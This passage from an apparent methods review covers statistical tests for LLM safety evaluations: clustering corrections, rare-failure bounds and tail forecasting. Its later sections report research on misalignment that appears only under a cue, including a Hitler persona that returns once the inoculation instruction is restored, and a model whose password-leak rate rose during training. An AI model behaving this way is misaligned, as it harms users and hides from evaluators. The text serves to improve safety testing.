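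A fitted single factor can avoid this problem by giving OR-Bench-Hard a negative weight, but it still misses other correlations between benchmarks. Models that did well on TruthfulQA also tended to do well on Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests (correlation 0.52). The factor behind these two benchmarks was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), so a single score that mainly reflects strictness would leave most of that correlation unexplained.

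The exact number of factors is less certain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the factor model directly to 5,055 items, adding a second factor greatly improved predictions for held-out language models, a third helped less, and two factors gave the best BIC. They treat "at least two" as the firm result. The language models are also not independent subjects. Of the 192, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so some of the factor structure may reflect which developers released the most models.

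These results are evidence against assuming local independence for a mixed set of safety items with one overall score. They don't show how strongly two items from the same benchmark depend on each other, because the study doesn't report Q3 values. Scoring each benchmark separately may remove much of the dependence, though in the work of Stewart and colleagues, HarmBench alone seemed to need separate abilities for its three types of item.

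Q3 measures dependence between items across many models, but an evaluator comparing two versions of one model needs to know whether items change together. Two phishing items could be locally independent across thousands of models, yet an update that weakens refusals of phishing requests could make a model's responses to both dangerous. Measuring that kind of dependence requires data from many updates rather than many unrelated models. An analyst could measure it by correlating the changes in individual items across the 104 fine-tuned versions that Domingues and colleagues trained.

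## What does dependence do to the tests, and how is it corrected?

The social sciences have a standard correction for clustered data, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced to language model evaluation. Let $s_{ic}$ be 1 if the response to item *i* of cluster *c* is harmful and 0 if it is safe, and let $\bar{s}$ be the average of all *n* labels. The *clustered standard error* of that average is

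$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_{ic}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If harmful responses are scattered at random, the deviations largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error, but the result is larger if the harmful responses bunch in a few clusters.

In the earlier example of 200 items from 20 templates, suppose that 20 responses are harmful. Four templates produce 8, 6, 4 and 2 of them, and the other 16 produce none. The mean is one harmful response per template, so the squared deviations are 49, 25, 9 and 1 for the first four templates and 1 for each of the other 16, for a total of 100. The clustered standard error of the harmful-response rate is √100/200, or 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.1 if the items were independent.

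For a paired comparison, the analyst applies the same formula to each item's change between the two conditions. Suppose 24 items flip towards harm and 8 flip away from it, so the harm rate rises by 8 points. Of the 24 flips towards harm, ten come from one template, eight from another, and one each from six others. The 8 flips away from harm come from eight further templates. The rise looks real with the ordinary standard error of 2.8 points, but the clustered standard error is 6.4 points, so the rise could easily be due to the choice of templates.

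The correction also matters when the average doesn't move. Suppose the phishing items and the self-harm items in the running example each come from two templates:

| Comparison | Expected change in mean | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A again | 0 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| B, then C | 0 | 3.1 points | 9.1 points |

An equivalence test with a ten-point margin would usually pass B and C with the ordinary standard error, but not with the clustered one. The gap between the two standard errors is also a clue to the hidden exchange, because it appears only when whole templates change together.

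When clusters are large, even a tiny correlation within them can matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro into 14 subjects. For one pair of models, a correlation of 0.0002 between changes on questions in the same subject raised the number of questions needed by 19%. In another comparison from the same ranking, accounting for the grouping by subject reversed the verdict.

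### When may an analyst swap labels?

Condition labels are *exchangeable* under a null hypothesis if swapping them leaves the joint probability of all the results unchanged. A paired permutation test usually swaps the labels of each item separately. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, does this by randomly reversing the sign of each item's difference between conditions. This requires every combination of reversals to be equally probable under the null hypothesis.

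That condition can hold even for ten variants of one template. If no item's harm rate changed and the model produced each response separately, whatever the variants have in common affects both sets of responses equally. The condition fails if something disturbs a whole template in one run, such as a broken tool that all ten variants use. It also fails if the claim is about phishing requests in general, because every update may make some templates more dangerous and others safer without any overall tendency, and the harm rates of each template's variants then change together. If the changes have a design effect of 5.5, a test that swaps items separately will raise false alarms about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

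Suppose all ten variants of one phishing template flip from safe to harmful. Swapping the old and new results separately for each item gives a p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.002, which is strong evidence that the model's behaviour changed on these ten items. But all ten may have flipped because of one phrase that the new version handles badly, so they don't count as ten separate confirmations that the model has become dangerous on phishing. Only tests with independently written phishing requests can show whether the problem goes further.

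Swapping labels for whole clusters corrects for the dependence, because all ten differences in a template then reverse together or not at all. The null hypothesis becomes that each template's results could equally well have come from either condition. In the example with 24 flips towards harm and 8 away, swapping labels by item gives a p-value of 0.007, while swapping them by template gives 0.39.

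Swapping whole clusters limits how small the p-value can be. With *C* clusters there are $2^C$ patterns of swaps, and the observed pattern and its mirror image produce equally large differences, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^C$. With five clusters that is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. With six clusters it is 0.031. An evaluator who tests 20 harm categories with a Bonferroni correction needs at least ten templates in each. If the phishing items come from only two templates, the smallest p-value for phishing alone is 0.5, however many variants there are.

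Swapping whole clusters also doesn't work with every statistic. The excess of flips over the noise floor, and the MMD with labels matched by prompt, don't depend on the direction of each item's change. Swapping a whole template therefore leaves them unchanged, and the p-value is always 1. To detect the exchange between B and C, the analyst must shuffle individual responses within each item and then count how many templates the changed items come from. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances do change when whole templates are swapped, so the test can use them to separate A from B.

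### Bootstraps, two-way clustering and mixed models

A *cluster bootstrap* gives a confidence interval for almost any statistic. The analyst draws 20 templates at random, with replacement, from the original 20, keeps all their items, and recomputes the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method assumes that the clusters, here the templates, are independent and numerous enough to represent their population. A subgroup confined to two of the 20 templates is missing from about 12% of the resamples, so a 95% interval for its size starts at zero.

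*Commutator Memory* (2026), a paper on steering language models, reports six effects. Their intervals all excluded zero when it resampled 30 individual trials, but only three did when it resampled the clusters, which were the three random seeds behind those trials. The paper rightly calls three clusters too coarse for a 95% interval. For an ordinary average, such an interval runs from the lowest of the three seed averages to the highest. If the true effect is zero, all three averages fall on the same side of zero a quarter of the time, and the interval then wrongly excludes it.

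Corrections for dependence can be unreliable when harmful responses are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) collected 84 responses to each of 20 items. For one interaction effect on harmful compliance, a large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025 and a cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper attributes the difference to unstable standard errors in the bootstrap, where some resamples contained almost no harmful responses. It therefore relies on 0.025, noting that the effect kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples. This explanation is plausible, but a large-sample test is also unreliable with 20 items and rare harms, so the result is better treated as unresolved.

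*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) treats each user of a chatbot as a cluster, because one person's questions tend to be related. It describes a two-stage bootstrap that resamples clusters and then items within them, and recommends a *wild cluster bootstrap* when clusters are few or uneven. In its usual form, the wild bootstrap keeps every cluster and randomly reverses the signs of all its residuals together, so five clusters again allow only 32 patterns. The paper's proof that the estimate is approximately normal assumes that the square of the largest cluster's size is small compared with the total sample. With ten-item templates and 200 items, the ratio is 100/200, which is not small.

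*Two-way clustering* is for responses that belong to two overlapping groups, such as an item and a respondent. The respondent may be a model, a simulated user or a judge. The analyst computes the clustered variance for each grouping and subtracts what both have counted:

$$V = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{respondent}} - V_{\text{item and respondent}} .$$

This assumes that two responses are independent if they share neither an item nor a respondent. It needs many clusters among both items and respondents, so 1,000 items don't make up for having only five models. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters and warn that with 11 to 20, a nominal 5% test raises false alarms 8% to 12% of the time.

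A *mixed-effects model* describes the dependence explicitly. For harm labels from several judges, it could be

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu + (\beta + b_c)\,x + u_c + \delta_i + v_j ,$$

where *P* is the probability of a "harmful" label and *x* is 0 under the old condition and 1 under the new one. The *fixed effect* β is the average change. The *random effects* $u_c$, $\delta_i$ and $v_j$ are the usual deviations of template *c*, item *i* and judge *j* from the average, and $b_c$ is how far the change in template *c* differs from β. The analyst normally assumes that each set of deviations follows a normal distribution, which is a poor description of two templates near 0.91 and 18 near 0.01.

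Leaving a term out of the statistical model can change the standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 points, because the analysis ignored that all models had answered the same questions. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of an ordinary paired test.

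But that model has no equivalent of $b_c$. Subtracting one model's score on a question from another's cancels the subject and question effects, leaving only independent noise. The model therefore assumes that every cluster changes by the same amount, which is false when an unchanged mean hides a subgroup that changed. Mandujano Reyes presents the approach as a generalization of Miller's clustered formula for differences, but the two agree only if the changes themselves aren't clustered.

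Mixed models can also fail without warning. In a first version of Mandujano Reyes's simulation with weakly clustered yes-or-no data, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero, although the clusters did differ. A zero estimate is therefore not evidence of independence. Three judges are also too few to estimate how much judges vary, so giving each its own fixed effect is safer.

| Remedy | Main assumption | With few clusters | Suitable design |
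|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping whole clusters | a cluster's results could have come from either condition | cannot reject at 5% with fewer than six | paired comparison with 6 to 50 templates |
| Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap | clusters are independent and represent a larger population | intervals are usually too narrow | dozens of templates or many users |
| Two-way clustering | only responses sharing an item or a respondent are dependent | the smaller of the two counts is the limit | many items crossed with many respondents |
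| Mixed-effects model | the model contains the right terms and distributions | variance estimates are unstable and may be zero | uneven designs, several judges per response |

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, evaluated the safety of six models on 600 prompts. They compared pairs of models with McNemar's test on matched prompts, and resampled whole prompts to get intervals for the pooled results. The resampling treats the 3,600 responses as 600 clusters, but it doesn't account for similarities between prompts.

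### Which effects survive clustering?

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports results with and without clustering. It studies whether a model's political stance moves towards the one implied by a question, a behaviour close to sycophancy. Some question pairs differed only in loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants", while others started from opposing premises. Ten models answered both kinds of question in multiple-choice and free-text formats, which makes 40 effects.

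The main analysis treated 23 combinations of topic and country as independent, and all 40 effects were significant. But there were only ten topics, and a model's answers about abortion in the United States and in Australia are probably related. After clustering by topic, 38 of the 40 effects remained significant. The exceptions were the premise effects in multiple choice for Command A (the p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.102) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (from 0.022 to 0.164). These were the two smallest premise effects, at 0.37 and 0.34 points on a five-point scale.

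The published p-values match a normal distribution, but ten clusters are few for that approximation. A *t* distribution with nine degrees of freedom, a common adjustment for so few clusters, leaves the same 38 effects significant. The largest p-value among them, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, rises from 0.014 to about 0.04.

The researchers also gave eight of the models short biographies of a user before asking survey questions. Each model answered up to 116 questions for up to 2,700 biographies, or roughly 300,000 responses. Two-way clustering by question and biography increased the standard errors by a median factor of 2.8. Of 176 coefficients, 28 lost significance: 18 for race, six for age and four for education. None of the coefficients for stated political ideology or gender lost significance.

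For ideology, the standard errors grew by a factor of 8 to 19. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of biographies, but each biography has 116 answers, so this can explain a factor of only about 11 (√116). The rest of the increase probably arises because ideology matters much more for some questions than for others.

Large effects have survived clustering in other papers too. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark, reran its analysis with 43 families of templates as clusters, and three interactions involving differences between models still had p-values below 10⁻²⁰. Values that small depend on a normal approximation, since a permutation test that swaps 43 clusters can't give a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻¹³, but the conclusion seems safe. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, clustering widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not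 change the ranking of models. Clustering is more likely to overturn small effects, including the differences of a few points that safety evaluators often have to judge.

### Should one cluster wherever there is correlation?

Many economists cluster their standard errors whenever they suspect that results within a group are correlated. A 2015 survey by Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller describes a consensus to "use bigger and more aggregate clusters when possible", stopping before there are too few clusters. On this view, an unnecessary correction does little harm in a large sample.

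Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to cluster standard errors depends on the design of the study and can't be decided from the data alone. Clustering is necessary if the researcher sampled clusters from a larger population, so that some clusters are missing, or if whole clusters received a treatment together. Otherwise, the researcher shouldn't cluster, even if doing so would change the standard error.

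The paper's main simulation resembles a case where an unchanged average hides subgroups. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of 100 clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. The simulation sampled individuals at random from all 100 clusters and assigned the treatment to each one separately. The clustered standard error was more than ten times the ordinary one, yet the ordinary confidence intervals were accurate and the clustered ones were far too wide. Because the sample included every cluster, the differences between clusters added no uncertainty about the average. If the 100 clusters had been a small sample from thousands, the clustered standard error would have been correct.

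For safety evaluations, the design-based rule seems better because the evaluator can decide before seeing any results whether the claim covers new templates or only the items at hand, whereas the observed correlation can differ between conditions. A wider interval prevents a developer from certifying too easily that nothing changed, but it can also give the developer a reason to dismiss a real rise in harm, so it is not always the cautious choice.

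The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because people who write test sets rarely draw templates at random from a list. Miller describes the larger population of questions as hypothetical. A clustered interval applies to other templates the same person might have written, and these may differ from what attackers write.

How conditions are assigned also matters. A paired comparison uses the same templates in every condition, but if each condition runs only once, on its own day or server, that day or server is its only cluster, and no formula can separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the day or server.

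### A procedure for a paired, clustered comparison

1. Write down whether the claim concerns only the items at hand or requests of their kind in general. For the items alone, shuffle responses within each item and don't cluster by template. For a general claim, continue with the steps below.
2. Record which template each item comes from. If several templates come from one seed or source text, use that as the cluster.
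3. Count the clusters in total and in each subgroup of interest. If a subgroup has fewer than six, write new templates instead of more variants.
4. Run every item at least twice under each condition. Spread the runs over several batches that each contain both conditions, so that a fault in one batch affects both.
5. Subtract each item's harm rate under the old condition from its rate under the new one. Report the average change with its ordinary and clustered standard errors and the number of clusters. If the clustered error is much larger, look for templates that changed as a block, even if the average change is zero.
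6. To test the average change, swap labels for whole templates. Use every pattern if there are 12 templates or fewer, and about 10,000 random patterns otherwise.
7. To look for changes that cancel out, shuffle responses within each item and test the excess of flips over the noise floor. Report how many templates the changed items come from as well as how many items changed.
8. Leave out one template at a time and repeat step 5. If the change disappears without one particular template, report it as a finding about that template, and test independently written requests on the same subject before claiming more.

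## What if the subgroup is rare or absent from the test items?

The methods described so far work only if the test set contains some of the dangerous items. A *rare* subgroup is among the kinds of requests the evaluator samples, but it is so small that a sample of ordinary size may miss it entirely. An *absent* subgroup occurs in contexts the evaluator never samples, such as coding requests in an evaluation of chat questions. Taking a larger sample of the same kinds of requests makes it more likely to include a rare subgroup, but won't add an absent one.

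### Drawing at least one dangerous item

Suppose an update affects 1% of the items in a large pool, raising their harm rate from 0% to 50%. The mean harm rate rises by half a percentage point (0.01 × 0.5). If the mean was 10% before the update, a comparison of means needs about 58,000 independent responses per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

Comparing item by item takes far fewer responses, but only if the test set contains an affected item. The probability that *n* randomly drawn items include no member of the subgroup is $0.99^n$, so a 95% chance of drawing at least one requires

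$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 items. A set of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. A single member also says little about what the subgroup has in common, and a 95% chance of drawing at least five takes about 910 items.

These numbers hold only if the items are independent. If the dangerous behaviour affects whole templates, a set of 300 items made from 30 templates, with ten variants of each, has only a 26% chance of including an affected template.

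### What zero harmful responses rule out

Evaluators often find no harmful responses at all. If the harm rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent responses are all safe is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 .$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 safe responses, the overall harm rate could still be 1%, for example if 2% of the requests have a harm rate of 50%.

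The right value of *n* depends on the claim. Suppose an evaluator samples ten responses to each of 200 items and all 2,000 are safe. The mean harm rate on those 200 items is then at most about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. For new items from the same pool, the bound rises to 3/200, or 1.5%, because the sample could have missed a few items that fail every time.

Establishing a very low failure rate this way requires a large sample. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.001% takes about 300,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, call the sample sizes needed to estimate such rare failures precisely prohibitive. Even if a million sampled responses were all safe, there could still be 30,000 harmful ones among ten billion.

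### Extrapolating from the riskiest items

Two items that have never produced a harmful response may still differ greatly in how close they come to producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to forecast the highest item harm rate in a much larger set:

1. Estimate the harm rate *p* of every item in the evaluation set, either by repeated sampling or by computing the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities.
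2. Convert each rate into a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of items that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer items, such as one in 100,000.

For example, suppose the highest rate is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 items and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of items grows tenfold. If that continues, the highest rate among 100,000 items will be about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

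Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of set sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest rate were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a single forecast can be badly wrong.

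The forecasting method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the evaluation set is large enough to show how the highest rates grow. In one experiment in Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), 0.32% of the prompts were optimized attacks. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a sample of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the small sample therefore described only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast was too low. The forecast was also too low for all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the risk was that a response would begin with an offensive word.

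They point out that no forecaster can predict the risk of rare inputs from common ones if the two are largely unrelated. They therefore fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The training needs a safeguard because a forecast can also become accurate when the model gets worse. Without the main safeguard, the forecast error fell, but the model's highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

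### Sampling from a less safe model

*Importance sampling* addresses a different kind of rarity, where the item is in the test set but seldom produces a harmful response. The evaluator samples from an altered model that produces harmful responses more often, then reweights them. If *P* is the probability of a response under the model being tested and *Q* its probability under the altered one, the estimated harm rate from *k* responses is

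$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j\,\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)},$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if response $x_j$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tested model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.0002. Among 500 responses from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. Sampling the tested model 500 times would yield no harmful response about 95% of the time.

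Angell and colleagues created the altered models by steering, and adjusted them to stay close to the originals because a large mismatch makes the importance weights erratic. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

It also covers only the items the evaluator supplies, and small changes in an item's wording can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. They then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks among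 the other 70%, with good results. Because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request must have appeared in both parts, so they tested prediction on new wordings of the same requests rather than on new subjects.

A newer method, from Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), combines the two ideas. It blends a model with a copy whose refusals have been disabled, measures how often each blend complies, and extrapolates to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, it matched plain sampling at identifying prompts on which the model can fail, with up to 30 times fewer responses. A commenter on the post objected that the altered copy may fail in different ways. For example, if the original's most likely insult is one the copy rarely uses, the extrapolated rate will be too low. Importance sampling has a related weakness, because it may miss responses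 that the altered model rarely gives, even though they would have large weights.

### Three false alarms about the shape of the tail

Extreme values can also suggest differences that don't exist. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether two models with equivalent average toxicity, both overall and in the worst tenth of responses, could still differ in their *tail index*. This number describes how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. It is zero if their frequency falls exponentially, positive if it falls more slowly, and negative if the scores have an upper limit.

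Zhou fixed the hypothesis and a set of checks before the main runs, then scored 30,000 completions from each of four open-weight models with an automated toxicity classifier. None of the six pairs of models passed all the checks, so the study rejected its own hypothesis. Along the way, three results looked like discoveries:

- *Too few extreme scores.* In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, but only 100 scores lay above the threshold that defined the tail. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A test of how well the statistical model fitted the data had raised no objection to the pilot.
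- *Scores piled up near a limit.* The classifier's scores can't exceed 1, and many toxic completions scored just below it. The tails appeared heavy, with indices from 0.9 to 1.2. After a transformation that removed the limit, the indices at a higher threshold were between −0.18 and 0.
- *One favourable threshold.* At one of five thresholds, a pair of models differed by 0.139 and passed every other requirement. The estimates changed too much at neighbouring thresholds for this to count.

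The rejection is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only one pair was similar enough in the other two measures to test the hypothesis, and its difference of 0.095 fell just short of the required 0.10. If the true difference were exactly 0.10, the protocol would detect it only about 46% of the time. Zhou also chose the final scale and threshold after seeing problems with the original ones, and hasn't yet shown that the protocol detects a true difference in real data.

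Jones and colleagues avoid the pile-up near 1 by transforming their rates, but they fit their line to only ten scores. Anyone using such a forecast should therefore repeat it with different samples and different numbers of top scores.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

No forecast from the sampled items helps if the danger lies in another context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. They tested three ways of preventing it:

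- diluting the harmful training data with harmless data
- training on harmless data afterwards
- *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that makes the harmful behaviour look requested or acceptable, and removes it afterwards

They mostly used eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each. They then added cues that resembled the training data. The table also includes a related dataset in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching.

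| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | Misaligned answers with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes among harmless recipes | fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code among harmless chats | answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mix | same | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | same | near 0% | 0.41% |
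| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | preparing a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

With a cue, the models showed the same broad misbehaviour as models without any mitigation. Besides bad code or bad recipes, they gave harmful advice and expressed extreme views.

Inoculation prompting had less predictable effects. In one experiment, the training data contained 90 examples in which the model answered as Adolf Hitler would, all in a special answer format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, the rate was 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. Restoring the training instruction ("When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character") raised the rate to nearly 100%, and instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back in some runs.

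The strength of the evidence varies. The dilution results for insecure code are large and consistent across two models. The 0.41% rate after later harmless training is only about ten answers out of 2,400. GPT-4o trained on insecure code for teaching showed only 0.3% misalignment with the teaching cue. In a partial replication of another inoculation experiment, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found 3 misaligned answers among 721 from Qwen3-32B. This is consistent with the low rate first reported for that model, but 3 answers are too few to conclude much from.

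Dubiński and colleagues describe their small-scale fine-tuning as a toy setting and didn't test reinforcement learning. They found that conditions closer to commercial training can weaken the effect. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers rather than another model's reduced misalignment under the exact training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning also helped. They don't advise against the mitigations, which often lower misalignment with and without cues, but they warn that a clean result on standard questions can create false confidence.

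### Why the original questions were not enough

If a fully repaired model and a conditionally misaligned one give the same distribution of answers to every standard question, any test based on those answers is equally likely to flag either model. This holds whether the evaluator counts flips, compares the text or samples each question a million times.

A sensitive test might pick up slight differences in wording, but those aren't evidence of harmful advice about fishing trips. The 3/*n* rule doesn't help either. Finding no misaligned answers among 800 limits the average rate on the eight standard questions to about 0.4%, but the fishing question wasn't one of the eight, so its rate could still be 8.7%.

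### Adding contexts

Misaligned answers can be easy to find if the evaluation includes the right context. At a rate of 22.3%, 12 answers to randomly chosen questions with the Python cue give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. At a rate of 0.41%, the same chance requires 730 answers. Asking the same questions with and without the cue also allows a paired comparison. The evaluator should run both versions on the original model too, since a cue can change the answers of a model that was never trained on harmful data.

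Training data is the best guide to which contexts to add to the test. Developers can search it for unusual formats, subjects and system prompts, but outside auditors usually can't. The search should include well-behaved data as well as harmful data, because *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples also increased misalignment. The increase appeared mainly in one matched domain for each kind of training, while broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable increase.

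Test items need variety in the type of task as well as the wording. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

Internal activations may help rank candidate contexts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the more strongly a prompt brought back suppressed behaviour, the closer its activations were to those of the inoculation context. Activation similarity predicted a prompt's strength better than text similarity alone. But an evaluator needs access to the activations and must already know the inoculation context.

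No list of contexts can be complete. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether a prompt contains code or mentions a class, allow more than a million combinations. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the input space may be too large to search thoroughly, and proposes research on how to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it.

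Finding no dangerous behaviour in hand-picked contexts gives no statistical bound on how common it is in other contexts. A random sample does give a bound, but it can be weak. If 60 randomly chosen contexts are all free of danger, up to 5% of the contexts in that population could still be dangerous. Sampling real user conversations covers contexts that nobody thought to write down, in proportion to how often they occur. The bound then applies to that traffic, but not to new uses of the model or to attackers who change their prompts.
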